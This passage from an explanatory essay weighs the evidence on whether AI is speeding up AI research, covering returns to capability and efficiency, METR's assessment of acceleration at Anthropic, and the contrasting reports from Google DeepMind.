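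AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve quickly. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work on a project, people do the other 10%, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The project can then go at most ten times faster than with people alone, however efficient the AI becomes. But if AI learns to do the last 10% without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

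Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above one. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After he excludes the progress that came from extra computation, the return for capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

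The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. In simulations across the whole range of inputs, both returns were above one in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty most, because both returns were above one in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

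He counts only staff as research input, which makes acceleration look more likely. Computation for experiments grew too, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research input tripled each year. With that figure, the return on efficiency would be 0.84 instead of 1.07. Other published estimates also fall on both sides of one. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

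The distinction helps explain why new abilities alone are not enough. An AI that can do a researcher's whole job is more capable, but if it needs a building full of chips to do one person's work, the company would do better to hire the person. The evidence suggests that AI is taking on new research tasks quickly, and that the cost of running it is more likely to limit the loop than a lack of ability.

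### Evidence from the companies

The best independent evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

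Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

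Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He says Anthropic commissioned it, whereas Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The approaching sale gave Anthropic, but not METR, a reason to want a favourable result.

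Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose that software and computation normally contribute half of progress each, and computation keeps growing as before. Software then has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to better software, labour has to speed up by the square of the software gain, or nine times. Because the threefold figure is uncertain, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

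Ten times as much labour thus produces only about twice as much progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that part of each gain is lost before it can help produce the next. He contrasts this with the standard picture of a closed loop, in which each improved AI improves itself more efficiently than the last. Cotra's calculation suggests how large the losses might be, but losses alone do not stop a loop from accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's model includes similar losses, and progress still speeds up when r is above one.

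The losses also make figures about code hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain in their own productivity at only 1.4 to 2 times. Code is one part of research, and more code may bring little progress if the team is waiting for experiments to finish.

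In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both statements could be true. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the usual pace. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal even if progress looks no faster than before.

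Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate weakens that part of his case, but a single doubling of pace does not refute his conclusion, because progress would also jump if r were 0.5 and AI had just begun to do much of the research. Progress would then slow again, as each further improvement required more research than the extra AI labour could supply. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far, but a year is a short time to notice them.

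Staff at the leading laboratories also increased two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but even steady growth in computation and staff helps companies keep making progress as new ideas get harder to find. A loop sustains itself only if progress would keep accelerating without that growth, and no company has tested this by pausing chip purchases and hiring. It would be easier for companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Outsiders could then estimate r from current research instead of from image recognition and chess.
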